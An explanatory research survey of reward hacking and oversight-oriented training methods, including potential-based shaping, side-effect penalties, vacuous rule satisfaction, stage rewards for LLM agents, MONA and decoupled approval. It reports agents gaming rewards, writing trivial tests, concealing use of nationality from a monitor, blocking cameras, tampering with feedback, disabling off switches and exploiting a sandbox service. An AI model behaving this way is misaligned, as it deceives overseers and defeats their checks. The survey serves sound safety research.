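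The designer might want to reward runs without a verdict, so that honest robots don't lose reward on them. Cleaning would then earn about 6.6 and freezing the camera 1.5, so cleaning would still look better. But a robot that learned to make a crucial record disappear every time could freeze the camera and earn the full 9. The exploits in this test were replays of recorded runs, so no agent was adapting to the checker.

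### Putting the record out of the agent's reach

Designers can protect the record by keeping it in an append-only log, where programs can add entries but nobody can change or delete old ones. They can also run the detector and the memory on a separate computer that takes no commands from the agent. If these protections work, the cleaning robot can't switch off its log, and the designer can always recompute the reward from the original entries.

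*BenchShield* suggests that isolating the scoring program can help a great deal. It examined six common protections using exploits from 178 task packages. The most effective was running the scoring program in a separate environment that receives only the files the agent is supposed to submit. This removed between 82% and 95% of the vulnerable packages in each of four categories: seeing hidden information, changing trusted files, passing undeclared files to the scoring program, and supplying the reward from an untrusted source.

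The protection depends on the computer that provides it. *BenchShield* assumes that the operating system, the container software and its own recorder work correctly. One agent in its collection found that the service managing its sandbox accepted requests without a password, and used the service to write an answer into a folder that only the administrator should have been able to change. A later check rejected the answer, so the agent earned nothing, but the same method might have let it alter a log file in that sandbox. The task's designers could not have found the service by reading the task's files, because none of them mentioned it.

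An append-only log can also be incomplete. *BenchShield* reconstructs an agent's commands from the messages the agent's software sends to the host. It can extract most network access from those commands, but it misses raw network connections opened by a program. If a command is too complicated to interpret, the checker treats it as a problem.

Finally, protecting a log entry from changes doesn't make it accurate. If the robot freezes its camera at step one, an append-only log will preserve nine pictures of a clean floor even though the floor is dirty. Moving the detector out of the robot's reach doesn't solve this either, because the robot can still change the scene the detector observes.

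None of the six protections prevented any of the cases in which the scoring program accepted a result that didn't mean what the designers intended. In one task, an agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the hidden answers in a public repository, converted them to the required format and submitted them. The submission reached the scoring program by the permitted route and earned the same reward as an honest solution.

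## Do rules about the whole path create bad incentives of their own?

An accurate record doesn't help if the rule applied to it rewards the wrong thing. Designers often base rewards on the path to encourage progress, discourage needless damage or enforce a procedure. An agent can sometimes earn such a reward without doing the job, or by undoing work that was already done.

### Rewards for progress

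Suppose a delivery robot starts three steps from a desk. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the desk, which ends the episode. Otherwise, the episode lasts 100 steps. To help the robot learn, the designer adds a reward of 1 for each step closer to the desk and nothing for a step away. The table compares this reward scheme with one that also subtracts 1 for each step away.

| Plan | +1 closer, 0 away | +1 closer, −1 away |
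|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the desk | 3 + 10 = 13 | 3 + 10 = 13 |
| Go back and forth for all 100 steps | 50 | 0 |
| Go back and forth for 96 steps, then deliver | 51 + 10 = 61 | 3 + 10 = 13 |

Under the first rule, the robot earns the most reward by pacing up and down and delivering the parcel just before time runs out. The published Boat Race reward has a similar flaw. Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes how Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres.

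Under the second rule, a step closer and a step back cancel out. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), the paper the slides present, turned this into a general method called potential-based shaping. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential. For each move from s to s′, the agent gets an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), in the notation of the lecture notes *Inverse RL*. In the delivery example, Φ is minus the distance to the desk.

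The γ matters when later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 and plain differences, the robot gains 1 for a step closer and loses only 0.9 for the step back, so each loop adds a small net reward. With the γ included, the first step closer earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, and going straight to the desk earns a total discounted bonus of 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3. Going back and forth forever also earns exactly 3. Every endless plan gets the same bonus, −Φ of the starting state, so the bonus can't make one plan better than another.

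Ng, Harada and Russell proved that such a bonus never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, so this kind of bonus is the only safe choice for a designer who knows nothing about how the environment behaves. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Devlin and Kudenko with extending the method to potentials that change over time.

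Without discounting, the robot keeps the difference between its last potential and its first at the end of an episode, so if time runs out one step from the desk, it has earned a reward of 2 without delivering anything. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, avoids this for temporal logic rules by giving one final potential to every run that satisfies the rule and a lower one to every run that breaks it. The expected return is then a constant plus a multiple of the probability of satisfying the rule, so the best policies stay the same.

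Shaping can still greatly affect what an agent learns. In one of Bacchiani's grid worlds, the agent had to visit several colours while avoiding walls and bombs. All 28 agents learned to do this with shaping, but none did with a reward only for satisfying the whole rule, even in checks of up to two million episodes. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain why. Shaping acts as a head start, because a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential as its initial estimates.

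According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robotics projects have nonetheless used simpler progress rewards that lack the guarantee. Potential-based shaping also preserves the optimal policy even when that policy is bad. If freezing the camera yields 9 and cleaning yields 7, freezing still yields more after shaping.

### Penalties measured against a baseline

Designers also want agents to avoid needless damage, such as breaking a vase, without listing everything that could break. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty β × d from the reward at each step, where d measures how far the world is from a baseline state and β sets the penalty's weight. Their main measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, compared with the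 baseline.

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, but using it also penalizes the agent for changes that others make. In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a person who eats it at the end of the belt, while the agent only has to walk to a goal square. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the agent avoids a penalty by knocking it off the belt first. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

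Krakovna and colleagues also tried comparing the world with the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing all episode. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer gains by interfering. But in the Vase world, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end unless the agent takes it off, which earns 50. The vase is broken in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each step on which the vase differs from the baseline. Over a 20-step episode, saving the vase yields 50 − 20 = 30. Saving it and then putting it back on the belt, so that it breaks after five steps, yields 50 − 5 = 45. Krakovna and colleagues call undoing the rescue in this way offsetting.

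The proposed fix is the stepwise baseline, the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its *last* action. The agent is then penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, and putting it back brings a new penalty instead of ending an old one. To catch delayed harm, the method also forecasts what would happen from both the actual state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing from then on. An agent that puts a vase on the belt is therefore penalized immediately, because only the forecast from the actual state contains a broken vase.

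The table shows average performance over 20 runs, where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. It uses the discounted version of relative reachability that penalises only losses. "High" marks results that the paper describes as good or near-optimal. In the Box world, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner.

| World | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction all episode | Stepwise inaction |
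|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | High | High |
| Vase | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Box | 0 | High | High | High |

In the Sushi world, the agent can reach its goal just as quickly with or without interfering, and in the Vase world it can put the vase back without losing reward. Even a tiny penalty can therefore decide what the agent does. The results show which behavior each baseline encourages, but not whether the agent would still choose that behavior if it had to give up much reward to do so.

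The inaction baseline also caused a problem in a world with an off switch that would end the episode before the agent reached its goal. Agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change did not. Bacchiani tested an explicit rule in a similar world. Agents trained on the ordinary task reward pressed a button that prevents interruption in 47 of 50 runs. Agents trained on the rule "reach the goal and never press the button" never pressed it.

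The stepwise baseline also has gaps. Suppose an agent is driving a car on a winding road. If it stopped acting at any moment, the car would crash, so the baseline forecasts a wrecked car and the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives another example. An agent has to leave the house to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the forecast damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to close it.

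The 2020 paper therefore recommends comparing with inaction from the start of the episode after all, and using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. The designer rewards the agent for every step on which the vase is safe, rather than once for rescuing it. With a reward of 3 per step and the same penalty of 1, keeping the vase safe for 20 steps yields 40, while letting it break after five steps yields 10. So the suggested fix for a penalty that compares whole histories is a state-based task reward, which must be larger than the penalty.

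The paper also tests a related method, which rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. The agent interfered with the sushi once per episode without a baseline and never with one. When a neural network estimated the reward, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one. The proof that the baseline removes the incentive to interfere covers only worlds without randomness.

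### Rules that an agent satisfies by avoiding them

Suppose a designer wants a cleaning robot to answer truthfully whenever its owner asks about the kitchen. In temporal logic, the rule is G(asked → F truthful), where G means "always", F means "eventually", and the arrow means "if … then". An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the robot satisfies the rule if nobody ever asks. It could prevent questions by switching off its microphone or leaving the room whenever the owner comes in.

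Suppose the robot has skipped the kitchen and gets a reward of 1 at the end if its run satisfies the rule. If it admits skipping the kitchen when asked, the owner sends it back to mop, which reduces its reward by 0.3, so honesty yields 0.7. Lying breaks the rule and yields 0. If the robot prevents the question, it still satisfies the rule, because the record is accurate and it has never told a lie. It then gets 1, minus whatever reward it loses by preventing the question.

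Engineers who verify hardware and software call this vacuous satisfaction. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) give the example of "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which holds in any system that never makes a request. They call the problem serious in practice because it misleads people into thinking a system is correct.

Bacchiani looked for it in trained agents. The test replaces the required response with something impossible and checks whether a successful run would still satisfy the rule. If it would, the response played no part in the success. In a taxi world, the rule required the taxi to visit a certain place after a maintenance warning. Every trained agent avoided the warning, so none of them showed whether it would have made the visit. (Avoiding a maintenance warning may be exactly what the owner wants, of course.)

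In another world, the agent crosses a frozen lake, and stepping on one square obliges it to visit a reset square later. An equally short route avoids the obligation. Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each kind of reward and measured how often successful runs avoided the first square, which made the reset clause irrelevant, compared with other agents that performed equally well. Rewarding agents only for satisfying the full rule raised this share by about 24 percentage points. Adding shaping lowered it by about 17 points, and the ordinary task reward made no clear difference. Both routes earned the same return, so the agents had no incentive to avoid the clause, and these differences came from the learning process.

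None of these agents obstructed anyone else, but *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a program that produced a plan to do so. The program computed its strategy from a rule instead of learning it. Two robots share a maze of six cells, and our robot must keep visiting its two corners if the other robot keeps visiting its own two. The program's solution was for our robot to move into the other robot's corner, or into the passage, and stay there forever. The other robot can then never complete its rounds, so the "if" part of the rule is false and our robot doesn't have to visit its own corners.

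Designers have several repairs, and most create new problems:

- They can require the trigger to occur, as in F asked ∧ G(asked → F truthful). The robot then fails if its owner happens not to ask, and it may gain by prompting an easy question.
- They can reward each truthful answer. The robot then gains by getting its owner to ask again and again, as with the rewards for progress.
- They can forbid known ways of preventing the question, such as switching off the microphone, but they have to think of them all.
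- They can force the trigger during tests, as Bacchiani advises. This shows how the agent answers when somebody does ask, but it doesn't remove the gain from preventing questions elsewhere.

Majumdar and colleagues instead require that the other robot can still fulfil its part, whatever has happened so far. For the cleaning robot, this would mean that the owner must always be able to ask. In their maze, the new algorithm found a plan in which the robots take turns in the passage. But this is a modal requirement, like always being able to return to the start, and they show that no rule about single runs can express it. A designer has to build it into the method that chooses the policy, and their method needs a full model of the maze.

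### Rituals in language-model agents

An agent can also carry out the steps of a procedure without achieving their purpose. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained language models to repair software and carry out tasks in a computer terminal, with rewards for the stages of the work. The agent first writes a plan. Another language model translates the plan into stages, such as reproducing a bug and checking the fix, and uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to state the conditions that must hold after each one. After the run, a language model assigns the agent's steps to the stages. Code checks the simple conditions and a language model judges the rest, so Lean guarantees that the conditions are combined correctly but not that each judgement is right.

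Each step's reward combines three scores. The outcome score α is 1 if the finished work passes its tests and −1 otherwise. The stage score β is 1 if the stage's conditions hold and −1 otherwise. The basic reward is α + 0.5β in a successful run and α + 0.2β in a failed one.

Wang and colleagues warn that a model could fool the judge with empty rituals. If a stage calls for repeated attempts to fix and retest, for example, the agent can simply run the same test command several times. They therefore add a third score, γ, which is −1 for a step that matches a list of useless behaviours and 0 otherwise. The list includes:

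- running the same command three times in a row
- rerunning a command within a stage without having changed anything
- commands that do nothing or only print fixed text
- steps before the last one that contain no action

A flagged step gets −1 or its basic reward, whichever is lower. This is never positive, so an agent can't earn anything by seeking out flagged steps.

| Run and stage | Ordinary step | Flagged step |
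|---|---|---|
| Run succeeds, stage conditions hold | 1.5 | −1 |
| Run succeeds, stage conditions fail | 0.5 | −1 |
| Run fails, stage conditions hold | −0.8 | −1 |
| Run fails, stage conditions fail | −1.2 | −1.2 |

β is capped so that a passed stage can never make a failed run look better than a successful one. The model makes 32 attempts at each problem, and β and γ count only if none succeeds or at least 75% do. Otherwise every step gets α.

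The cap is weaker than it looks, though, because before training on the rewards, the method subtracts their average within each kind of stage and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose all 32 attempts fail, and half the steps in a stage get −0.8 and half −1.2. The training signal is then +1 and −1, and would be the same if the weight on β were 0.02 instead of 0.2. On problems the model can't yet solve, training therefore depends entirely on the stage judgements and the list of useless behaviours. In such a run, a ritual that fools the judge gets −1 even when it is penalised for being on the list, still more than the −1.2 for honest work in a stage that fails.

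To test the list, Wang and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters for 30 steps with and without γ. The model solved 56.0% of SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, when trained with γ and 49.4% when trained without it. The version without γ also made 18.7% more tool calls than the version with it. It repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training, and it learned to print pointless text and run placeholder commands. Such behaviour almost disappeared with γ.

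The fully trained models improved on their starting points in every benchmark:

| Benchmark | 9B before | 9B after | 27B before | 27B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Verified | 44.0% | 64.2% | 83.0% | 84.2% |
| TerminalBench-2.0 | 19.3% | 32.8% | 64.7% | 68.2% |
| TerminalBench-2.1 | 16.1% | 29.5% | 69.6% | 77.3% |

The benchmarks test finished work, so the gains can't come from rituals alone. But Wang and colleagues measured reward hacking only with the checks they also used as penalties, so a low count shows that the model stopped doing what those checks detect. It might have learned to get past the rules against repetition by changing a comment between two runs of the same test.

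In a separate check of the stage rewards, another language model reviewed 5,912 of them and judged 4.84% wrong, often because the original judge had seen only part of a long record. The paper doesn't report how many of these errors favoured the agent, or whether such errors became more common during training, as they would if the agent were successfully hacking the judge.

Wrong work can also pass a stage without any trickery. In one task, the model had to write a program that lists the legal moves in a chess position. After 80 training steps, its attempt passed five of six stages, including the final verification, but failed two of the task's four tests. The program allowed a player to castle out of check, which the rules of chess forbid, and the model's plan did not include that rule.

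## Does rewarding steps instead of results prevent multi-step manipulation?

Wang and colleagues rewarded the stages of a task as well as the finished work. A more radical proposal ignores results during training and rewards each step only for how good it looks to a supervisor. The agent then has no measured result to fake. But it can still gain by manipulating the evaluations of its later steps, unless training also stops crediting early steps with later rewards.

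### The case for supervising the process

In 2022, Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for literature reviews, argued for process-based supervision, which judges whether each step of the work is the right thing to do. Most machine learning instead keeps whatever produces good measured results. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its plan and its parts, although nobody had launched one before.

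One of Ought's examples is an AI that advises a business. If it is trained on outcomes, it learns to recommend the trades, hires and product launches that raise returns. Training on process instead teaches it to recommend what looks good in advance to a person who has AI tools and time to examine the decision. Ought prefers training on process because some results, such as the long-term effects of a vaccine, take decades to arrive, and because a capable system may find it easier to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution than to do the work being measured.

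The approach requires breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own. In a literature review, for example, one step finds candidate papers and another checks whether each is a randomised trial. Ought also warned that developers will feel pressure to abandon this structure, because they can nearly always improve a measured result by training all the parts together. The parts then stop doing the separate jobs that people understood. Image recognition and language processing both moved from separate parts to training everything together.

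Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, analysed the writer Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea, in which the AI thinks in a sealed environment, without live internet access or human contact, and then proposes a step, such as sending an email. A person sometimes judges the proposal before anyone carries it out, and that judgement adjusts only the thinking the AI has done since its previous proposal. The AI may think for five hours in a way that nobody can follow. On Byrnes's reading, the essential rule is that no training signal ever passes back through real events.

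Suppose an AI sends a slightly misleading email to a supplier and gets a better price, and nobody notices why. Training on results reinforces the email, and later bolder ones. If training uses only a person's judgement of the draft, the better price doesn't affect the training. Byrnes agrees that this method solves the problem. But it also trains the AI to write proposals that look better than they are, and he expects its explanations to drift into disinformation wherever the auditor can't check them. He considers this much less dangerous than an AI that manipulates people into helping it escape.

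### Why step rewards alone do not prevent tampering

Ordinary training adds up step rewards over the episode, so an early step that gets no reward itself can still raise the total by corrupting what comes later.

Suppose a supervisor gives the cleaning robot approval of 1 for each of the three steps it takes to clean the floor, and 0 for anything else, including freezing the camera. The robot still gets 1 for each clean image.

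| Plan | Image rewards | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, then idle | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeze the camera, then idle | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Freeze the camera, then clean | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Ordinary training favours freezing the camera first and cleaning afterwards. The approval gets the floor cleaned, but the owner no longer has a working camera. Giving more approval for cleaning wouldn't help, because the robot can still collect it after the freeze. Subtracting more than 2 for freezing would help only if the supervisor recognises that freezing is harmful.

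### How MONA changes the objective

Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to avoid relying on that recognition. The table shows what the agent maximises when it picks action a in state sᵢ.

| Training | Objective |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | r(sᵢ, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards |
| MONA | rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a) |

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the supervisor's forecast of later benefits. The agent still acts for the whole episode. To train a neural network this way, Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval, and treat every step as a complete episode.

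At the cleaning robot's first step, neither action changes the image yet, so cleaning is worth 0 + 1 = 1 and freezing is worth 0 + 0 = 0. The same comparison holds at steps two and three, so the robot cleans the floor. The supervisor doesn't have to notice the freeze or know it is harmful, as long as she sees no reason to reward it.

The result depends on the short horizon. If training credits each action with two steps of reward and approval, freezing first and cleaning are each worth 2. With three steps, freezing first is worth 4 and cleaning is worth 3.

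Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version with causal influence diagrams. In ordinary training, the agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards. Under MONA, it has a control incentive over the state, immediate reward and approval at its own step, but not over anything later, because no arrow in the diagram leads from later states to a reward the agent is optimizing.

The theorem covers only incentives, so an agent can still end up hacking by accident. If the first half of a long hack earns a high immediate reward, a myopic agent may learn it and then be one step from the reward for finishing the hack. A shorter horizon doesn't always lower the return. In one small example from the paper, an agent with a one-step horizon earns 91, while an agent with a two-step horizon picks the other path and earns −91.

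Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent can outperform the person it learns from. If the approval for each action equals the reward an expert could expect to collect afterwards, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. If it equals what the best possible policy would collect, the agent's policy is also the best possible, as measured by the reward as written. The approval has to come from someone who wants a clean floor, because the cleaning robot collects the most clean images by freezing the camera, and approval calculated from the best possible image reward would favor doing that.

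### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings, giving both the same rewards in each setting. Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's lighter language models, on two-step tasks.

In the coding task, the model first wrote ten tests for a Python problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the program's reward.

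Suppose thorough and trivial tests both get full marks, worth 0.1, and the model's program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. If we ignore length, ordinary training gives a total reward of 0.7 for writing thorough tests and 1.1 for writing trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. When MONA trains the test-writing step, the reward is 0.1 for either kind.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later, it often wrote programs that returned a constant. These programs earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less reward but did better on the separate tests. Both patterns come from ten training runs per method.

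The setting was partly artificial. The prompt described the model as a bad programmer and told it to write incorrect solutions, because otherwise it would have had little left to learn. *MONA Three Month Later* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, reports that in early versions of the task the model hardly ever tried to hack, so ordinary training also produced safe behaviour. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about how training affects hacking once a model tries it, but little about how often models would try it.

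In the loan task, the model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary, although nationality predicted which decision would earn the reward. The ordinary agent used nationality without the monitor detecting it, while the MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

A fourth setting gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, such as signalling their limits through their opening bids, but went back to competing, as they did under MONA.

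The remaining experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent should push only one box into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. Since an episode lasts at most 50 steps, delivering both boxes earns at least 1.5, while delivering one earns less than 1.

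### What happens as the horizon grows

In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues could vary the horizon from one step to the full 50. They calculated approval from a policy that does the job properly and sometimes added random noise to imitate a less reliable supervisor.

With accurate approval, the one-step agent delivered a single box as intended, but more runs ended in hacking as the horizon grew. Noisy approval made agents with the shortest horizons worse at the task, so agents needed a longer horizon to succeed. Even with very noisy approval, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. Agents with no approval also needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval.

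The safe range of horizons depends on how long the hack takes. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, depending on the setting. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A designer who doesn't know what the hack looks like can't use this to set the horizon and would have to choose a cautiously short one.

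Neural-network agents showed the same contrast between ordinary training and MONA in ten trials of each. To test whether MONA agents avoid the hack only because they never discover it, Farquhar and colleagues started from an agent that always hacked. MONA training stopped the hacking and taught the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a new agent needed. So the change in incentives matters, beyond any effect on what the agent tries.

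Suppose the designer keeps ordinary training but rewards only the first box. Blocking the camera then takes extra steps and adds no reward, so the agent does best to deliver one box directly. This reward wouldn't need any memory, because the number of boxes left on the grid shows whether one has already gone in. The designer would have to know about the double delivery to write the rule, but the approval in these experiments relied on similar knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues calculated it from a reward that gives 1 for the first box and −1 for each later one. A real supervisor might give similar approval by imagining how to deliver one box, without thinking of the hack, but Camera Dropbox doesn't test that.

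### When approval depends on results

MONA's protection fails if the approval for a step depends on what the step leads to. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen model read the agent's summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the approval for the summary. The agent still had a one-step horizon, but it learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality.

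The cleaning robot would have the same problem if its designer set the approval by simulating the rest of the episode and counting clean images. Freezing the camera would get an approval of 9 and cleaning would get 7, so even a myopic robot would freeze the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to set approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Nobody has tested the full ordering.

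| How the supervisor sets approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally, and asks whether the step would help | Rules out plans that the supervisor couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | The agent may make a step look more useful than it is |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee the reward from a hack without mentioning the hack |
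| Finishes the task personally in a simulator | The agent may nudge the supervisor into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Approval rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases and used it in their main language-model experiments. The paper first suggests prediction markets as a source of approval but later warns about them. The follow-up says the supervisor can't use a highly accurate forecaster at all, because approval would then track results again, including those the agent achieves by hacking.

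### Learned approval and larger models

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from an exact calculation that no human supervisor could match. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that calculation with approvers that learn from examples.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval (released data) | 0% | 99.9% |
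| MONA with the best learned approver | 0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the original figures without repeating the training. For the bottom row, Heath trained two simple classifiers on steps sampled from recorded episodes. One estimated the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. Heath used the difference between the two probabilities as approval.

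The 0% in the bottom row is weak evidence of safety. Heath's agents trained for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. The best agent's average return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 that an agent gets by wandering for 50 steps without delivering anything. An agent that can rarely push one box into the hole is unlikely to push in two. Heath makes the same point, and adds that longer training could either improve performance or bring the hacking back. The approver also learned from examples of hacking, which required somebody to be able to recognise the hack, and MONA's main attraction is that it doesn't require this.

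No published experiment appears to have tested MONA on a model larger than Gemini 1.5 Flash, or on language-model tasks of more than two steps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA as a way to address deception by AI agents.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) takes the opposite approach and makes the credit for every step depend on results. It addresses tasks in which the agent gets a single reward at the end. Its method works back from the final result to estimate how much each step contributed, which gives the agent more detailed feedback. But if the agent succeeded by blocking a camera, the method could correctly identify that step as decisive and reinforce it.

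### Tampering within a single step

MONA does not prevent hacks that earn reward immediately. In the coding task, for example, the model could write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. The theorem also leaves the agent with a control incentive over its own approval. If the cleaning robot can persuade its supervisor that freezing the camera will protect the lens, the robot may get approval of 1 for freezing it.

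Two DeepMind papers had already explored this limit in 2020. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) introduces a three-dimensional world that stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks. The agent is supposed to collect apples, but it can also change its feedback by pushing or carrying the blocks.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained several agents in this world (*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, 2020). The approval came from a network that had already learned the task with secure rewards.

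| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| One-step training on approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| One-step training on decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% presumably reflects accidental contact. The two approval agents in the table used a policy-gradient method. With Q-learning, the tampering rates were 26% for ordinary approval and 12% for decoupled approval.

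One-step training removed most of the tampering. In the cases that remained, the agent collected apples as intended until its route took it next to a block, which it then picked up. It didn't go out of its way to reach one. Short-sighted training may therefore be enough to prevent tampering when opportunities for it lie far from the agent's normal work. It is less likely to be enough when the work consists of talking to the person who gives the feedback.

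Decoupled approval deals with some of the remaining cases. The agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another, which it draws independently from the same policy. Suppose pressing a button adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor gives, and the honest scores are 1 for cleaning and 0 for pressing. If the agent gets feedback on the action it takes, pressing earns 10 and cleaning earns 1. With decoupling, the button affects both possible questions equally:

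| What the agent does | Score if it asks about cleaning | Score if it asks about pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Presses the button | 11 | 10 |
| Cleans | 1 | 0 |

Cleaning scores 1 more than pressing in both rows, so training favours cleaning. The proof assumes that tampering shifts all scores by the same amount, so it doesn't cover an action that raises only its own score, such as a message that convinces the supervisor that sending such messages is a good idea. Supervisors also have to judge actions that the agent never takes, which can be harder.

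Uesato and colleagues also tried penalising tampering whenever a trained detector flagged it. The detector worked well on a separate agent that hadn't trained against it. But an ordinary agent trained with the penalty learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered in 84% of episodes.

### How much performance would it cost?

An agent that relies on a supervisor for foresight can't easily learn strategies that the supervisor finds surprising. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made a move against Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a mistake and later admired. A supervisor who had to forecast the move's value would have given it little approval. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on existing systems and recommended better monitoring for those instead. They developed MONA for future systems whose strategies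 people can't evaluate.

How much performance is lost by rewarding steps instead of results depends on how good the ordinary reward is. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a surprising strategy that wins is better. In the coding task, the reward was flawed, and the strategies that MONA failed to learn were harmful. An agent can therefore earn a lower measured reward while doing better work.

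Byrnes expects rewarding steps to limit advanced systems much more, perhaps so much that they couldn't do anything significant. He imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email a bolt supplier to ask at what temperature its factory tempers steel. The auditor can't tell whether this question is useful without knowing a great deal about the design so far. Training favours whichever proposal looks best to her, so she would have to pick the useful question out of a thousand similar ones, not just confirm that a good question is good.

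Steps that gather information are especially hard to judge. Suppose the AI says it is unsure about a laser safety rule and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor can't see whether the AI is really unsure, so training rewards whatever sounds most convincing. Byrnes warns that his estimate assumes a future AI that learns in roughly the way a human brain does, and may not apply to language models.

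Designers can reduce the drawback by letting the agent do more between approvals, but this also gives it more room to hack within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps no larger than the supervisor can evaluate accurately. For a chatbot, one reply may be a suitable step. According to the follow-up, training chatbots on people's ratings of individual replies is already close to MONA. For an agent that writes and runs a whole program between approvals, a one-step horizon might offer little protection.

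### Could a myopically trained model still plan ahead?

A model can make long-term plans even if its training never rewards them. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models learn to predict one word at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. They also say that even if reinforcement learning doesn't encourage multi-step hacks, a model may pursue them because of a character its developers gave it.

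Byrnes gives a more detailed argument for how such plans could arise. If the AI thinks a lot before each proposal, training rewards it for thinking well, which includes setting subgoals, planning, and predicting how the auditor will react. To predict the auditor's reaction, it must also predict what its proposals would lead to, because the auditor cares about that. Expecting certain long-term results tends to go together with approval, so the AI may come to want those results for their own sake.

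Training would correct an AI that gave up approval now to get something later. But as long as wanting later results helps the AI propose steps that the auditor likes, training strengthens that desire. The desire may conflict with getting approval only in an unfamiliar situation, where a capable AI could do something irreversible before the next audit. Byrnes worries about this much more if the AI can think for an hour with a large scratchpad than if it produces each proposal almost immediately.

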